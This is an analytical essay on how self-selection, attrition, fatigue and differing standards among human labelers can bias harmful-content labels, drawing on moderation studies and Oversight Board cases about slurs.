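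*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators working for contractors, mainly in Asia and Latin America, and a smaller group in the United States. Questionnaire scores suggested post-traumatic stress disorder in about 26% of the moderators in each group, and depression in between 42% and 49%. The American study also included data labelers and technical support staff whose jobs didn't involve much graphic material. The moderators' post-traumatic symptoms were about 1.5 standard deviations more severe than those of these other workers. Labelers who read harmful content all day may therefore have more in common with moderators than with other labelers.

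The international survey included only people who had been moderating for at least three months. It missed anyone who found the work unbearable and quit in the first few weeks, so it may understate how many people the job harms. Surveys can also overstate harm if distressed people are more willing to answer. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, suspected that this had happened in earlier anonymous surveys, one of which had found moderate to severe distress in 35% of moderators. They surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company and found the same level of distress in 24%. The higher response rate may explain some of the difference, but these moderators were also younger, mostly lived in Asia rather than Europe, and had spent less time in the job.

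A study of moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs shows how missing people can hide how much the others changed. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) measured burnout on a scale from 10 to 50. The 311 moderators surveyed in their first three months averaged 17.50. Only 131 of them also had a survey from their 11th to 16th month. The average for those 131 rose by 1.2 points, from 16.85 to 18.02. Comparing their later average with the starting average of all 311 would show a rise of only half a point.

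The 180 moderators with no later survey must have averaged about 18.0 at the start, over a point more than those who had one. This fits the idea that people who are struggling leave first, but it doesn't prove it, because some of the 180 had started too recently to have a third survey and others may have stayed at TaskUs but declined to answer. The burnout scores were fairly low throughout. TaskUs, which employs both the researchers and the moderators, screens applicants for resilience and gave these moderators mental health training.

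Even if distressed people leave first, the labels may not change much, because distress only imperfectly predicts how someone labels. People also leave for reasons that have little to do with the content. Hindi (2023), in *Online content moderators likely to experience burnout, study suggests*, reports that volunteer moderators burn out partly from daily exposure to toxic behavior, but also from lack of time and conflicts with other moderators. Departures for reasons like the last two needn't bias the pool. None of these studies of moderators compared the early labels of people who left with those of people who stayed, which a collector would need to do to find out whether attrition matters.

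### The same people, later on

Labeling can change considerably even when no labelers leave. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues had the same three students label 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative or neutral, among other options. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random labels would produce, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The students also gave the same label several times in a row more often, which may mean they were paying less attention.

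Tiredness may not be the whole explanation. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labeled a tweet within a minute of one another and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Labels in the later batches were more spread out in time, probably because of exams and deadlines. The students couldn't see one another's labels in the software, but with agreement as high as 0.98, they may sometimes have worked side by side and talked. They were also labeling sentiment rather than harm, and a fall in agreement doesn't show whether people are becoming stricter or more lenient.

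More direct evidence comes from a 2024 study of hate speech labeling by Beck and four colleagues, summarized in Beck's *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025). The more tweets people had already labeled, the less likely they were to label the next one hateful or offensive. The effect was statistically significant but small.

The data for that study came from an experiment by Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), described in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They recruited 917 Americans on Prolific and gave each person up to 50 tweets to label. People in the dataset labeled an average of 49 tweets each, so attrition can't explain much of the change. The researchers also randomly assigned people to different versions of the task. Some people judged whether a tweet was offensive and whether it was hate speech before seeing the next one. Others answered one of these questions for all their tweets, then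 went through the tweets again to answer the other.

| Label | Timing of the second question | Flag rate when asked first | Flag rate when asked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | Straight after the first | 58.5% | 58.8% |
| Offensive | After all the tweets | 59.0% | 54.4% |
| Hate speech | Straight after the first | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech | After all the tweets | 33.5% | 31.8% |

Asking about offensive language second changed the labels only when people had already gone through all their tweets once. This suggests fatigue or habituation, and Kern and colleagues propose fatigue as a possible cause. The drop in hate speech labels was about as large when the second question came right after the first, so fatigue probably isn't the main reason for it. Perhaps some people who had just called a tweet offensive felt less need to call it hateful as well.

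If fatigue did cause the fall in "offensive" labels, a habit of clicking "no" is a more likely explanation than random clicking. Random clicking pulls every flag rate toward 50%, so it would have raised the rate for hate speech. If people automatically clicked "no" on about one tweet in 13 on the second pass, the rate for offensive language would fall from 59.0% to 54.4%.

### Desensitized or more alert?

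Desensitization is a weakened reaction to something after repeated exposure. Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018), in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, linked exposure to hate speech with lower sensitivity to it in two nationally representative surveys of 1,007 and 682 people. The surveys have a self-selection problem, because people who don't mind hate speech may spend more time where it is common. Soral and colleagues also ran an experiment, which avoids this problem, but it had only 76 participants.

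In *When Hatred Becomes Mundane*, Langenkamp tested whether American workers from Mechanical Turk get used to particular insults. They read a set of offensive statements, then rated those along with new ones. The main analyses didn't support the prediction that they would rate the repeated statements as less offensive. The workers did rate later statements as slightly less offensive than earlier ones, whether or not they had seen the statements before. In the one study that asked about past exposure to hate speech, that exposure had no relationship with the ratings.

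The largest experiment found changes in both directions. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,622 Germans and Americans to act as moderators and judge eight invented posts each. People rated the second to eighth posts as less hateful than the first but were more likely to want them deleted. They also became less tolerant in general. The half who judged the posts before answering questions about free speech were about eight percentage points less likely than the others to agree that people should be able to express deeply offensive opinions publicly.

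These results are compatible if people rate a post's hatefulness by comparing it with others they have seen. A crude insult may seem extreme as the first post someone sees and mild after a death threat, but the same person may also grow fed up and want both removed. The wording of a labeling task could then determine which way the labels drift. Labelers who grade severity might become more lenient over time, while those who decide what to block might become stricter.

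Being targeted by hate speech may affect people differently from reading it as a moderator. *SEM analysis of agreement with regulating online hate speech* found that victims were more aware of its social harm and more supportive of regulation. But in Munzert and colleagues' data, people who said they had been targets were no more likely than others to choose sanctions. Any loss of sensitivity may be reversible. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms* cites research in which exercises that encouraged empathy made people more sensitive to hate speech again.

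Experience can also improve labelers' judgment. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) treats roughly the first 25 tweets as a separate phase, because people speed up as they get used to the task. A new labeler might flag every swear word and later learn that the guidelines allow friendly swearing. That labeler would then flag less often but more accurately.

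A collector can distinguish this kind of learning from habituation by checking which messages people have stopped flagging, not just how many. Suppose a labeler sees 100 messages a week, of which 20 are clear threats and 20 are friendly swearing. The labeler flags all 40 in the first week but only 30 in a later week. If the labeler now lets half the swearing through, practice is the likely reason. If the labeler misses half the threats, they are probably tired or numb.

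All the experiments on harmful content described here lasted for one short task, while a commercial labeler may read such material for months. Small effects could accumulate, or they could level off after the first hour. Labelers also learn things over a long period that no short experiment can measure. Interviewees in *Content Moderation Futures* said that moderators are the first to notice new trends and that companies lose this knowledge when turnover is high. An experienced labeler's replacement may be more easily shocked by an open threat but may not recognize a coded insult.

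## How far judgments of harm differ between people

Losing Ruth from a labeler pool biases the labels only if she would judge messages differently from Dana. People disagree about harmful content, but some of that disagreement comes from carelessness or unclear messages, and some is unrelated to who takes the work. Selection matters most when people apply different standards and those standards correlate with who takes the work.

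### Error, ambiguity and differing standards

Sometimes two people label an item differently because one of them has made a mistake. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) mentions a picture of a kayak labeled as a dolphin, which is wrong whatever the labeler's context or outlook.

Other items are ambiguous. In *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people rated AI-generated images for harm. One image came from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping". "Violent" was by far the most common reason people gave for calling it harmful, and several commented that the paint looked like blood. Four people chose "not harmful". Two people with identical views on violent images could disagree about this one because one judges the picture and the other judges the prompt.

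People can also agree about what a piece of content is and still judge it by different standards. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, showed Americans false headlines. Even Republicans who agreed that a headline was false were half as likely as Democrats to say it should be removed.

Training labelers can reduce errors, and extra context can reduce ambiguity, but neither makes people with different standards agree. A skewed pool of labelers is therefore most likely to affect the labels through its standards. In practice, these causes of disagreement are hard to separate. Arhin and four co-authors relabeled samples from three datasets of toxic text under different assumptions, such as that the speaker belonged to the group mentioned, and the labels changed with the assumption. So if a dataset doesn't identify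 the speaker, a "harmless" label may reflect a tolerant standard or a charitable guess about who was talking.

### Beliefs and ratings of racist posts

Many later studies build on *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), in which 641 American workers from Mechanical Turk rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism on a five-point scale. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The workers then answered questions about their beliefs.

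The table shows how some of their traits were related to finding the anti-Black posts offensive. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in ratings associated with the trait. Cohen's d is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Trait | Relationship with rating anti-Black posts as offensive |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 |
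| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be unrestricted | r = −0.39 |
| Conservative rather than liberal | r = −0.37 |
| Woman rather than man | d = 0.32 |
| Black rather than White | d = 0.30 |

With equal numbers of men and women, a d of 0.32 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. Gender therefore accounts for 2–3% of the variation in these ratings, while racist beliefs account for about 26%. Race also made a modest difference, but both groups found the posts fairly offensive. Black workers rated them 3.85 out of 5 on average, and White workers 3.59.

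The strongest correlation is partly to be expected, because the questionnaire on racist beliefs partly measures whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts claims that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Some workers may have rated that post as harmless because they agreed with it. The correlation is therefore less informative about psychology, but it is still a problem for anyone collecting labels, because the dataset contains the same label whatever the worker's reason for choosing it.

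Sap and colleagues also ran a study closer to ordinary labeling, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The associations between ratings and beliefs about racism and hate speech were in the same direction but weaker, and some were only borderline significant. This study measured each belief with a single question, which may have weakened the associations.

The same beliefs had different effects on other kinds of posts. Conservative workers, and those with more racist beliefs, were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Workers with traditional values rated swearing as more toxic. The same person can therefore be strict about one kind of post and lenient about another. If a pool lost its most conservative members, it would probably flag more racist posts and fewer posts that merely contain dialect or swearing.

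Judgments of misogyny also vary with labelers' beliefs. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues asked 109 Mechanical Turk workers to label tweets sent to women in public life. Workers' politics, personality and sexist attitudes all affected how many tweets they labeled as hate speech.

*Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger survey to test whether such differences persist when a post is plainly hateful. The 13,475 respondents, from ten countries, saw a post that called its targets "filthy animals" and demanded their punishment. 72% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account, but the share ranged from 56% in the United States to 82% in France.

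Within each country, Theocharis and colleagues compared people who had earlier placed themselves near opposite ends of a scale from valuing free speech to valuing protection from harm. Those who favored protection were more likely to want removal or suspension, by 11 percentage points in Slovakia and by 30 in Sweden and the United States. The gap between left and right was 14 to 24 points in most countries, but was not clear in Slovakia or South Africa. Whether the post attacked someone's gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation mattered much less.

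This is good evidence of differing standards, because the post left little room for error or ambiguity. But the question was what a platform should do about the post. Someone can find a post hateful and still oppose removing it, so the gaps might be smaller if people judged only whether the post is harmful.

### Members of a group and outsiders

Members of a group that a post targets may judge the post differently from outsiders. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ModelCitizens* with 828 Americans and 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Jews, women and LGBTQ+ people. Three members of the relevant group and three outsiders rated each post. The members' verdict differed from the outsiders' on 27.5% of the posts.

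That figure alone doesn't show that membership matters. If 30% of members and 30% of outsiders would call a particular post toxic, two randomly chosen sets of three people would reach opposite majority verdicts about a third of the time.

The direction of the disagreements is better evidence, because chance disagreements would not consistently lean one way. Outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but they rated content about Asians as less toxic. For Latino, Mexican and Muslim targets, outsiders overestimated and underestimated harm about equally often. Replacing members with outsiders would therefore raise some toxicity ratings and lower others.

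Part of the gap may come from how Suvarna and colleagues worded the question. They asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it targeted, so outsiders had to guess how members of that group would feel. Wang and colleagues asked people about harm to themselves and to others, and found that they consistently expected images to be more harmful to others. If outsiders make the same assumption about posts, some of their extra "toxic" labels are mistaken guesses rather than signs of a stricter standard.

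Ambiguity may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Many of the posts also appeared with invented comments before and after them. This context reduced disagreement between group members and outsiders about posts on Asian and Black people, but increased it for posts on the other six groups.

Other research found the opposite for at least one group. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Goyal and colleagues in which LGBTQ people tended to find homophobic content more toxic than others did. One possible reason for the difference is that Goyal's team used real comments on news articles, while the posts in *ModelCitizens* came from a collection of machine-written text. A collector can't assume that members of a group will always be stricter or always more lenient about content that targets it.

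Members of a targeted group also disagree with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as signs of solidarity. They asked 21 Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women to label 100 posts for each of three slurs. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

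The participants were recruited through professional networks for AI researchers, so they probably had more in common than members of these groups usually do. The sample was very small, and posts without context are hard to interpret. Even so, recruiting two or three members of a group doesn't show what the group as a whole thinks.

### How little demographics explain

Several studies suggest that a labeler's age, gender or race is a weak predictor of how that person will label. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analyzed ten datasets of subjective judgments, several of them about toxic or offensive text. Labelers' recorded traits explained no more than 10.6% of the variation in ratings in any dataset. The texts explained up to about 70%, and between 25% and 70% remained unexplained. By contrast, similar traits explained 72% of the variation in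 how Americans said they voted in the 2012 presidential election.

In Sap and colleagues' larger set of posts, one of the ten datasets, demographics and attitudes together explained only 4.5% of the variation in ratings, although racist beliefs alone had explained 26% in the 15-post study. The two figures are not directly comparable. The 26% is for each person's average rating of five similar posts, and averaging removes much of the randomness in single ratings. The 4.5% is for single ratings of very different posts, which vary mostly because some posts are far worse than others. Among people reading the same post, the recorded traits explain about 10% of the variation.

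In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individuals' labels, using ratings by 2,614 people for five tasks, including judging offensive comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. When the training data included some of a person's ratings, giving the model that person's identification number improved its predictions much more than giving it their age, gender, race and education. For people whose ratings were not in the training data, these four traits barely helped.

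The traits helped mainly with people whose combination of traits was unique in the data. For those people, a description such as "Hispanic, 40 to 44, a woman, a college degree" identifies a single labeler. The model seems to have learned how particular people label, rather than how Hispanic people or women do. It may have missed real but subtle group patterns, especially in the tasks with only one or two hundred labelers.

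The earlier study by Orlikowski and Röttger's team found a similar result with 5,002 people who rated comments for toxicity. Adding information about labelers' groups did not significantly improve predictions, and randomly assigned groups did about as well as real ones. This is a weaker test because the model had already learned from each person's own labels, so demographics could add less. The "ecological fallacy" in the paper's title is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

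Sap and colleagues found that women rated anti-Black posts as more offensive than men did on average (d = 0.32), but gender is a poor guide to any one person's rating. If the ratings are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen woman would rate the posts as more offensive than a randomly chosen man about 59% of the time. Guessing from gender which of the two was stricter would therefore be wrong in about four cases out of ten.

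Some apparent demographic effects may be statistical accidents. In one dataset, 262 people gave 13,036 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were. An analysis that treats each rating as a separate person's opinion can mistake the strictness of a few older people for an effect of age. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalyzed the data, allowing for each person's general level of strictness. They then found no clear effect of any demographic trait by itself, either in this dataset or in a second one, on hate speech.

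Maurer and colleagues found that some of the labelers' traits mattered for particular kinds of comment. For example, the more hateful words a comment contained, the more offensive older labelers found it, while younger labelers' ratings depended much less on such words. The method pushes small, uncertain effects toward zero, so it could have missed modest differences between groups.

The evidence on gender has limited relevance to judgments of harm. In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues found few significant differences between men and women in how they rated emotions in headlines, the similarity of words, the sentiment of tweets and whether a writer believed a statement. None of these tasks involved harm, and Biester and colleagues warn against extending the result to other tasks.

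Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a study by Salminen and others in which people from 50 countries rated comments for hatefulness. The average ratings differed significantly between countries, but individuals differed more than countries did.

### Partisans who agree more than they think

Americans often assume that Democrats and Republicans want to protect different groups from hate speech. For *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) asked 3,357 American adults to decide whether to remove sets of posts or deactivate the accounts behind them. The survey randomly varied the group under attack, the severity of the language and the identity of the poster.

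Supporters of both parties were more willing to act against posts attacking Black or Jewish people than against posts attacking White people. Both groups also acted more often when the language was more severe. They differed over posts attacking Palestinians, which only Democrats prioritized over posts attacking White people.

Democrats underestimated how often Republicans would remove posts attacking Black people, and Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove posts attacking White people. A data collector who relies on party stereotypes could therefore expect the wrong kind of bias from a labeler pool dominated by one party.

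But Democrats removed more of almost everything, usually by 10 to 20 percentage points. Pools of either party's supporters would rank most of these posts in a similar order, and would differ mainly in how bad a post had to be before they acted. A developer can partly correct this bias by moving a classifier's cut-off, but not fully, because the gap between the parties varied. It was 4 points for deactivating an account that had only criticized a group, and 25 points for removing dehumanizing posts.

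### Small shares of variation and real gaps

A trait can explain little of the variation in individual labels and still shift a pool's average. Suppose two groups of equal size read the same message, and 45% of one group and 35% of the other flag it. The overall flag rate is 40%, and the variance of a yes-or-no label is the flag rate times one minus the flag rate, or 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Each group's rate is 0.05 from the overall rate, so the variance between groups is 0.05², or 0.0025. Group membership therefore explains only about 1% of the variance, even though the groups' flag rates differ by ten percentage points.

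The table gives the same calculation for larger gaps. The last column shows how far a pool's flag rate would be from the correct 40% if people from the more lenient group outnumbered those from the stricter group three to one.

| Gap between the groups | Variation explained by group | Bias in a three-to-one pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1% | 2.5 points |
| 20 points | 4% | 5 points |
| 40 points | 17% | 10 points |

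The last row shows the imagined town, where strict people flag 60% of messages and lenient people flag 20%. That gap is large because the town's two halves are defined by how they judge. In Hu and Collier's data, all the recorded traits together explained at most about 15% of the variation among people reading the same text, and usually much less. Having too many men or young people among the labelers would therefore probably bias a typical label by a few points rather than ten.

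Averages can also hide larger gaps on particular items. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, simulate two comments on which men and women clearly disagree, but in opposite directions. When the ratings of both comments are combined, men and women appear to give the same mix of answers, so gender seems irrelevant.

In Sap and colleagues' study, conservative workers rated anti-Black posts as less toxic than other workers did, but rated posts in African American English as more toxic. Hu and Collier's analysis gives each trait a single average effect across all the texts in a dataset, so if it were applied to these posts, the opposite effects would partly cancel out. A trait can therefore explain little of the overall variation in ratings even when groups differ substantially on both kinds of post.

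Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos measure how divided labelers are on each comment, then test whether grouping them by a trait explains the division better than random groups of the same sizes do. In four datasets on toxicity, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies, gender and race consistently explained some of the division. Divisions were sharper between groups that differed more, such as irreligious and very religious people.

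Demographics still didn't explain all of the disagreement. In the two datasets with about five labelers per comment, some comments remained divided no matter how Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos grouped the labelers. They suspect that the datasets had too few labelers with the relevant viewpoint, or none. With so few labels per comment, some uneven splits are also likely to be due to chance.

### When the demographics look balanced

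Because demographics only weakly predict how someone labels, a pool with too many young men may be less biased than it looks. For the same reason, a pool that matches the census can still be biased, like the imagined town's pool with the right age mix.

Most of the variation in how people judge the harm of the same message remains unexplained. The traits that matter for selection are those that affect both these judgments and who takes the work. Attitudes and past experience of abuse plausibly do both. Sap and colleagues found that people who think hate speech does little harm rate racist posts as less offensive, and such people presumably mind reading it less too. But none of these studies measured whether they are more likely to accept labeling work.

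Indirect evidence suggests that the people easiest to recruit online have unusual views. Theocharis and colleagues found that heavy users of social media were less likely to want hateful posts removed. People who look for paid tasks online may well be heavy users, which would make a pool too lenient. But in Sap and colleagues' 15-post study, 59% of the Mechanical Turk workers were liberal and only 29% conservative, even though the researchers had recruited for political diversity. That imbalance would make a pool stricter about racist posts. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger in a particular pool.

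Recording more traits helps only if they are related to people's standards. Political leaning would capture part of the difference in standards in the United States but almost none in Slovakia, where left and right want about the same amount of content removed. A Slovak pool could match the country on age, gender and politics and still contain too many people who put free speech first.

Few dataset collectors have the information to check whether judgments of harm differ between groups of labelers. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, reports that more than half give no demographic information about their labelers. Age and gender appear in 33 datasets each, but only three datasets record political leanings, and seven record labelers' previous experience with the subject, social media or online abuse.

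## Whose view of harm the labels should represent

Nobody can calculate a labeler pool's selection bias until the collector has chosen a target population. If a Slovak pool has a larger share of people who put free speech first than the country does, it is biased as a sample of Slovaks in general. The same pool might be about right for a filter on a forum whose members all joined because it removes so little.

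### One comment, five target populations

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about what to remove from Facebook and Instagram. Its *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes a Facebook comment from Ecuador, posted under a photo of a singer's band. The commenter twice called another user "my cholo" and told them they had to be in the next tour. "Cholo" is an old insult for Indigenous and mixed-race people from poorer backgrounds. Some of those people now use it with pride, and in Ecuador it is often a term of affection. Meta removed the comment as hateful, then restored it after the Board raised the case.

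A collector who showed this comment to labelers could want the label to represent any of five groups.

| Target population | Probable label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The public in Ecuador | Harmless | The word is often affectionate there |
| Facebook's users worldwide | Uncertain | Many don't know the word, or know it only as an insult |
| People whom others have insulted with the word | Divided | Some have reclaimed it and some may still find it painful |
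| Experts on Ecuadorian Spanish | Harmless | They can tell how the speaker meant it |
| The authors of Meta's policy | Harmless | The policy allows slurs in a positive context |

Only the last label is documented, in Meta's statement on the same case, *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026). The other four are guesses. The groups are also partly answering different questions. An expert can say what the speaker meant, but that doesn't settle whether the comment hurts someone who grew up hearing the word as an insult. In an earlier case about Arabic slurs, the Oversight Board noted the concern that some audiences may still hear the word as a slur, whatever the speaker intended.

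Suppose 10% of Ecuadorians, 30% of Facebook's users and 50% of the people whom the word targets would flag the comment. If 30% of the labelers in a pool flag it, the pool is 20 points too strict to represent Ecuadorians, matches Facebook's users, and is 20 points too lenient to represent the people targeted. If the labels should instead reflect Meta's policy, the 30% who flagged the comment made a mistake, and a majority vote would correct it.

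A system's users are a self-selected group too, so their views may leave out those of people the system harms. People who left a platform because of abuse are no longer users, and the person at risk from a chatbot may never have been one. If someone asks a chatbot for help harassing a neighbor, a survey of users could include the person asking but not the neighbor.

### The case for ignoring self-selection

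A developer could reply that the labelers' own views don't matter, because their job is to apply a written policy. A labeler who finds a slur funny can still see that the policy forbids it. If everyone gives the label that the policy requires, the selection bias is zero, even if the pool of labelers is unrepresentative. The collector could then let anyone who dislikes harmful content decline the work without biasing the labels.

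*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive labeling. In descriptive labeling, the collector asks labelers for their own views, as in a survey. In prescriptive labeling, the collector writes down one view and asks labelers to apply it. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a company that wants a filter to enforce its rules needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues object to datasets whose creators never chose between the two, because the labels then neither survey people's views nor apply one view consistently.

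The choice affects how a collector should treat disagreement among labelers. In prescriptive labeling, disagreement means that a labeler has made a mistake or that the guidelines need work. In descriptive labeling, disagreement may be what the collector wants to record. Representing a population can then take dozens or hundreds of labelers per message.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions matter by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups of 20. All labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. In the last column of the table, a score of 0 is chance level and a score of 1 is perfect.

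| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of the disagreement, while a short definition removed none. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) had similarly found that showing people a definition moved their opinions partly toward it but didn't make their labels more reliable.

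This is good evidence for the developer's argument, although the experiment was small and didn't compare people who accept such work with people who refuse it. The experiment also suggests how much bias might remain. In the imagined town, the self-selected pool's flag rate is ten points too low. If a detailed policy settles 90 of every 100 messages, and strict and lenient people differ as before on the other ten, the pool's overall flag rate is only one point too low. But its flag rate on the ten unsettled messages is still ten points too low, and those are the messages from which a classifier learns where to draw the line.

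### What a policy leaves to the labeler

Meta's rule on slurs has this kind of gap because it allows positive uses only when the speaker's intent is clear, and the intent of "my cholo" is clearer to someone from Quito than to someone who has to look up the word. Despite the exception for positive uses, Meta wrongly removed all five posts that the Oversight Board considered together, only one of which was in English. In the Arabic case, the Board found that moderators received their guidance in English and recommended translating it into the dialects they use.

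The principles in a policy can also conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Telling the user to relax may reduce their anxiety, but it may also be inaccurate, and it doesn't direct them to a doctor. The labeler has to decide whether reassurance, accuracy or a referral matters most. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) points out that the finished label shows which reply the labeler chose but not how they weighed the principles.

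Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which of two replies each of 21 principles favored. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of the pairs in two safety datasets. When no principles conflicted, the human labelers had still chosen the reply the principles didn't favor 29% of the time in one dataset and 14% in the other. These disagreements don't show that labelers disobeyed a policy, because they hadn't been working from these principles and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them. But the conflicts between principles suggest that a list of sensible principles leaves many choices to the labeler.

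Labelers can also read the same instructions differently. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) inferred simple rules from each labeler's answers in DICES, the dataset of safety ratings by 123 people. Some labelers had marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions could fix that. Others thought it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject instead of objecting to what the user had said. The safety experts who made the answer key considered such replies safe, but the policy didn't specify whether they were. Clarifying the policy on this point means deciding whose standard is right, which can be a choice between values.

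What a policy's definition covers can matter more than how long it is. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 Americans rate bias in news articles. On a six-point scale, ratings of "linguistic bias" averaged 3.77 when the definition was about word choice and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. Longer versions of the same definition made little difference. The effect of raters' own politics was below the researchers' preset threshold for a meaningful effect, which supports the developer's argument. But raters given the same definition disagreed a good deal, with overall agreement of 0.39, where 1 is perfect.

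This remaining disagreement could still bias a pool of labelers. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot should always object to racism may be more likely to quit a job that requires reading racist conversations all day.

Revising the rules can reduce the problem. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had a panel of AI models apply rules to 5,000 real scenarios. The models agreed more after the researchers rewrote ambiguous rules or told the models how to interpret them. Human labelers might not respond the same way, and they would have to remember the extra rules.

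### Who chose the policy

If labelers apply a policy perfectly, their labels represent the view of harm held by the people who wrote it, who are usually a much smaller and less typical group than the labelers. Those people can also revise the policy. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes* reports that Meta revised its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025. After a revision like that, the same labelers could correctly give the same post a different label.

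Some developers have asked the public what rules their models should follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and a partner organization collected principles for a chatbot from about 1,000 American adults. According to He and colleagues, participants submitted over 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes, and the final list contained statements with enough support in each of the opinion groups that emerged. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide, whose views largely matched the company's rules for its models. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some of the rules.

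Exercises like these probably put off fewer people than a job that involves reading abuse, but participants can still decline, so selection bias is possible too. The results may also be too vague to settle hard cases. He et al. criticize principles such as choosing the "most acceptable" response, which leave the labeler to decide what is acceptable.

### Equal votes or more say for the people at risk

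When the labelers' own views do matter, the collector has to decide how much each person's view should count. A proportional pool matches the population's makeup and gives everyone an equal vote, so nobody has to decide which groups deserve special treatment. But it can leave a small group with almost no influence on how messages about that group are labeled.

Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the population. In a proportional pool of 100 people, all five members of the minority flag a message about them, as do 19 of the other 95. Only 24% of the pool has flagged the message, so a majority vote labels it "harmless". To reverse that result, the collector would have to count each minority member's vote more than 11 times as much as anyone else's. With only five labelers per message, about 77% of messages (0.95^5) would reach no member of the minority, so there would be no minority vote to weight.

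Munir and colleagues relate this dispute to two ideas of justice, one about applying the same rules to everyone and the other about removing actual injustices. On the second view, equal votes aren't enough if one group keeps suffering from the results. The Oversight Board reasoned similarly in the Arabic case when it said Meta must consider the effects on particular marginalized groups as well as overall performance. If a group writes 2% of all posts and a filter gets half of them wrong, the filter can still be right on 99% of all posts.

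There are two main reasons to give a targeted group more say. One is that its members know things other people don't, such as what a word means among friends. A collector can sometimes put that knowledge in the guidelines, and outsiders may then label just as well. The other reason is that its members bear the harm. Guidelines can't transfer that to outsiders, so this is a stronger argument for giving the group extra votes. He and colleagues describe a study that offers this argument some support. In it, people who chose rules for AI without knowing how the rules would affect them became more willing to protect the worst-off.

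But the collector still has to decide which groups qualify for extra votes. One of the five posts that Meta restored was a video of a rap battle in which a Black rapper used the n-word and a white rapper, in reply, replaced it with "cracker", an insult for white people. A rule that favors whichever group a word targets would give Black labelers extra votes on the n-word and white labelers extra votes on "cracker". A rule based on historical oppression would give them only to Black labelers.

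Giving a group more say is also different from removing whatever offends any of its members. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding minority groups' rules to the majority's, so that a model treats a message as unsafe if any group would. This can raise the flag rate but never lower it. The combined rules could remove an affectionate comment containing "my cholo" because another group disliked the word, even though the speaker may belong to the group that the rules are supposed to protect.

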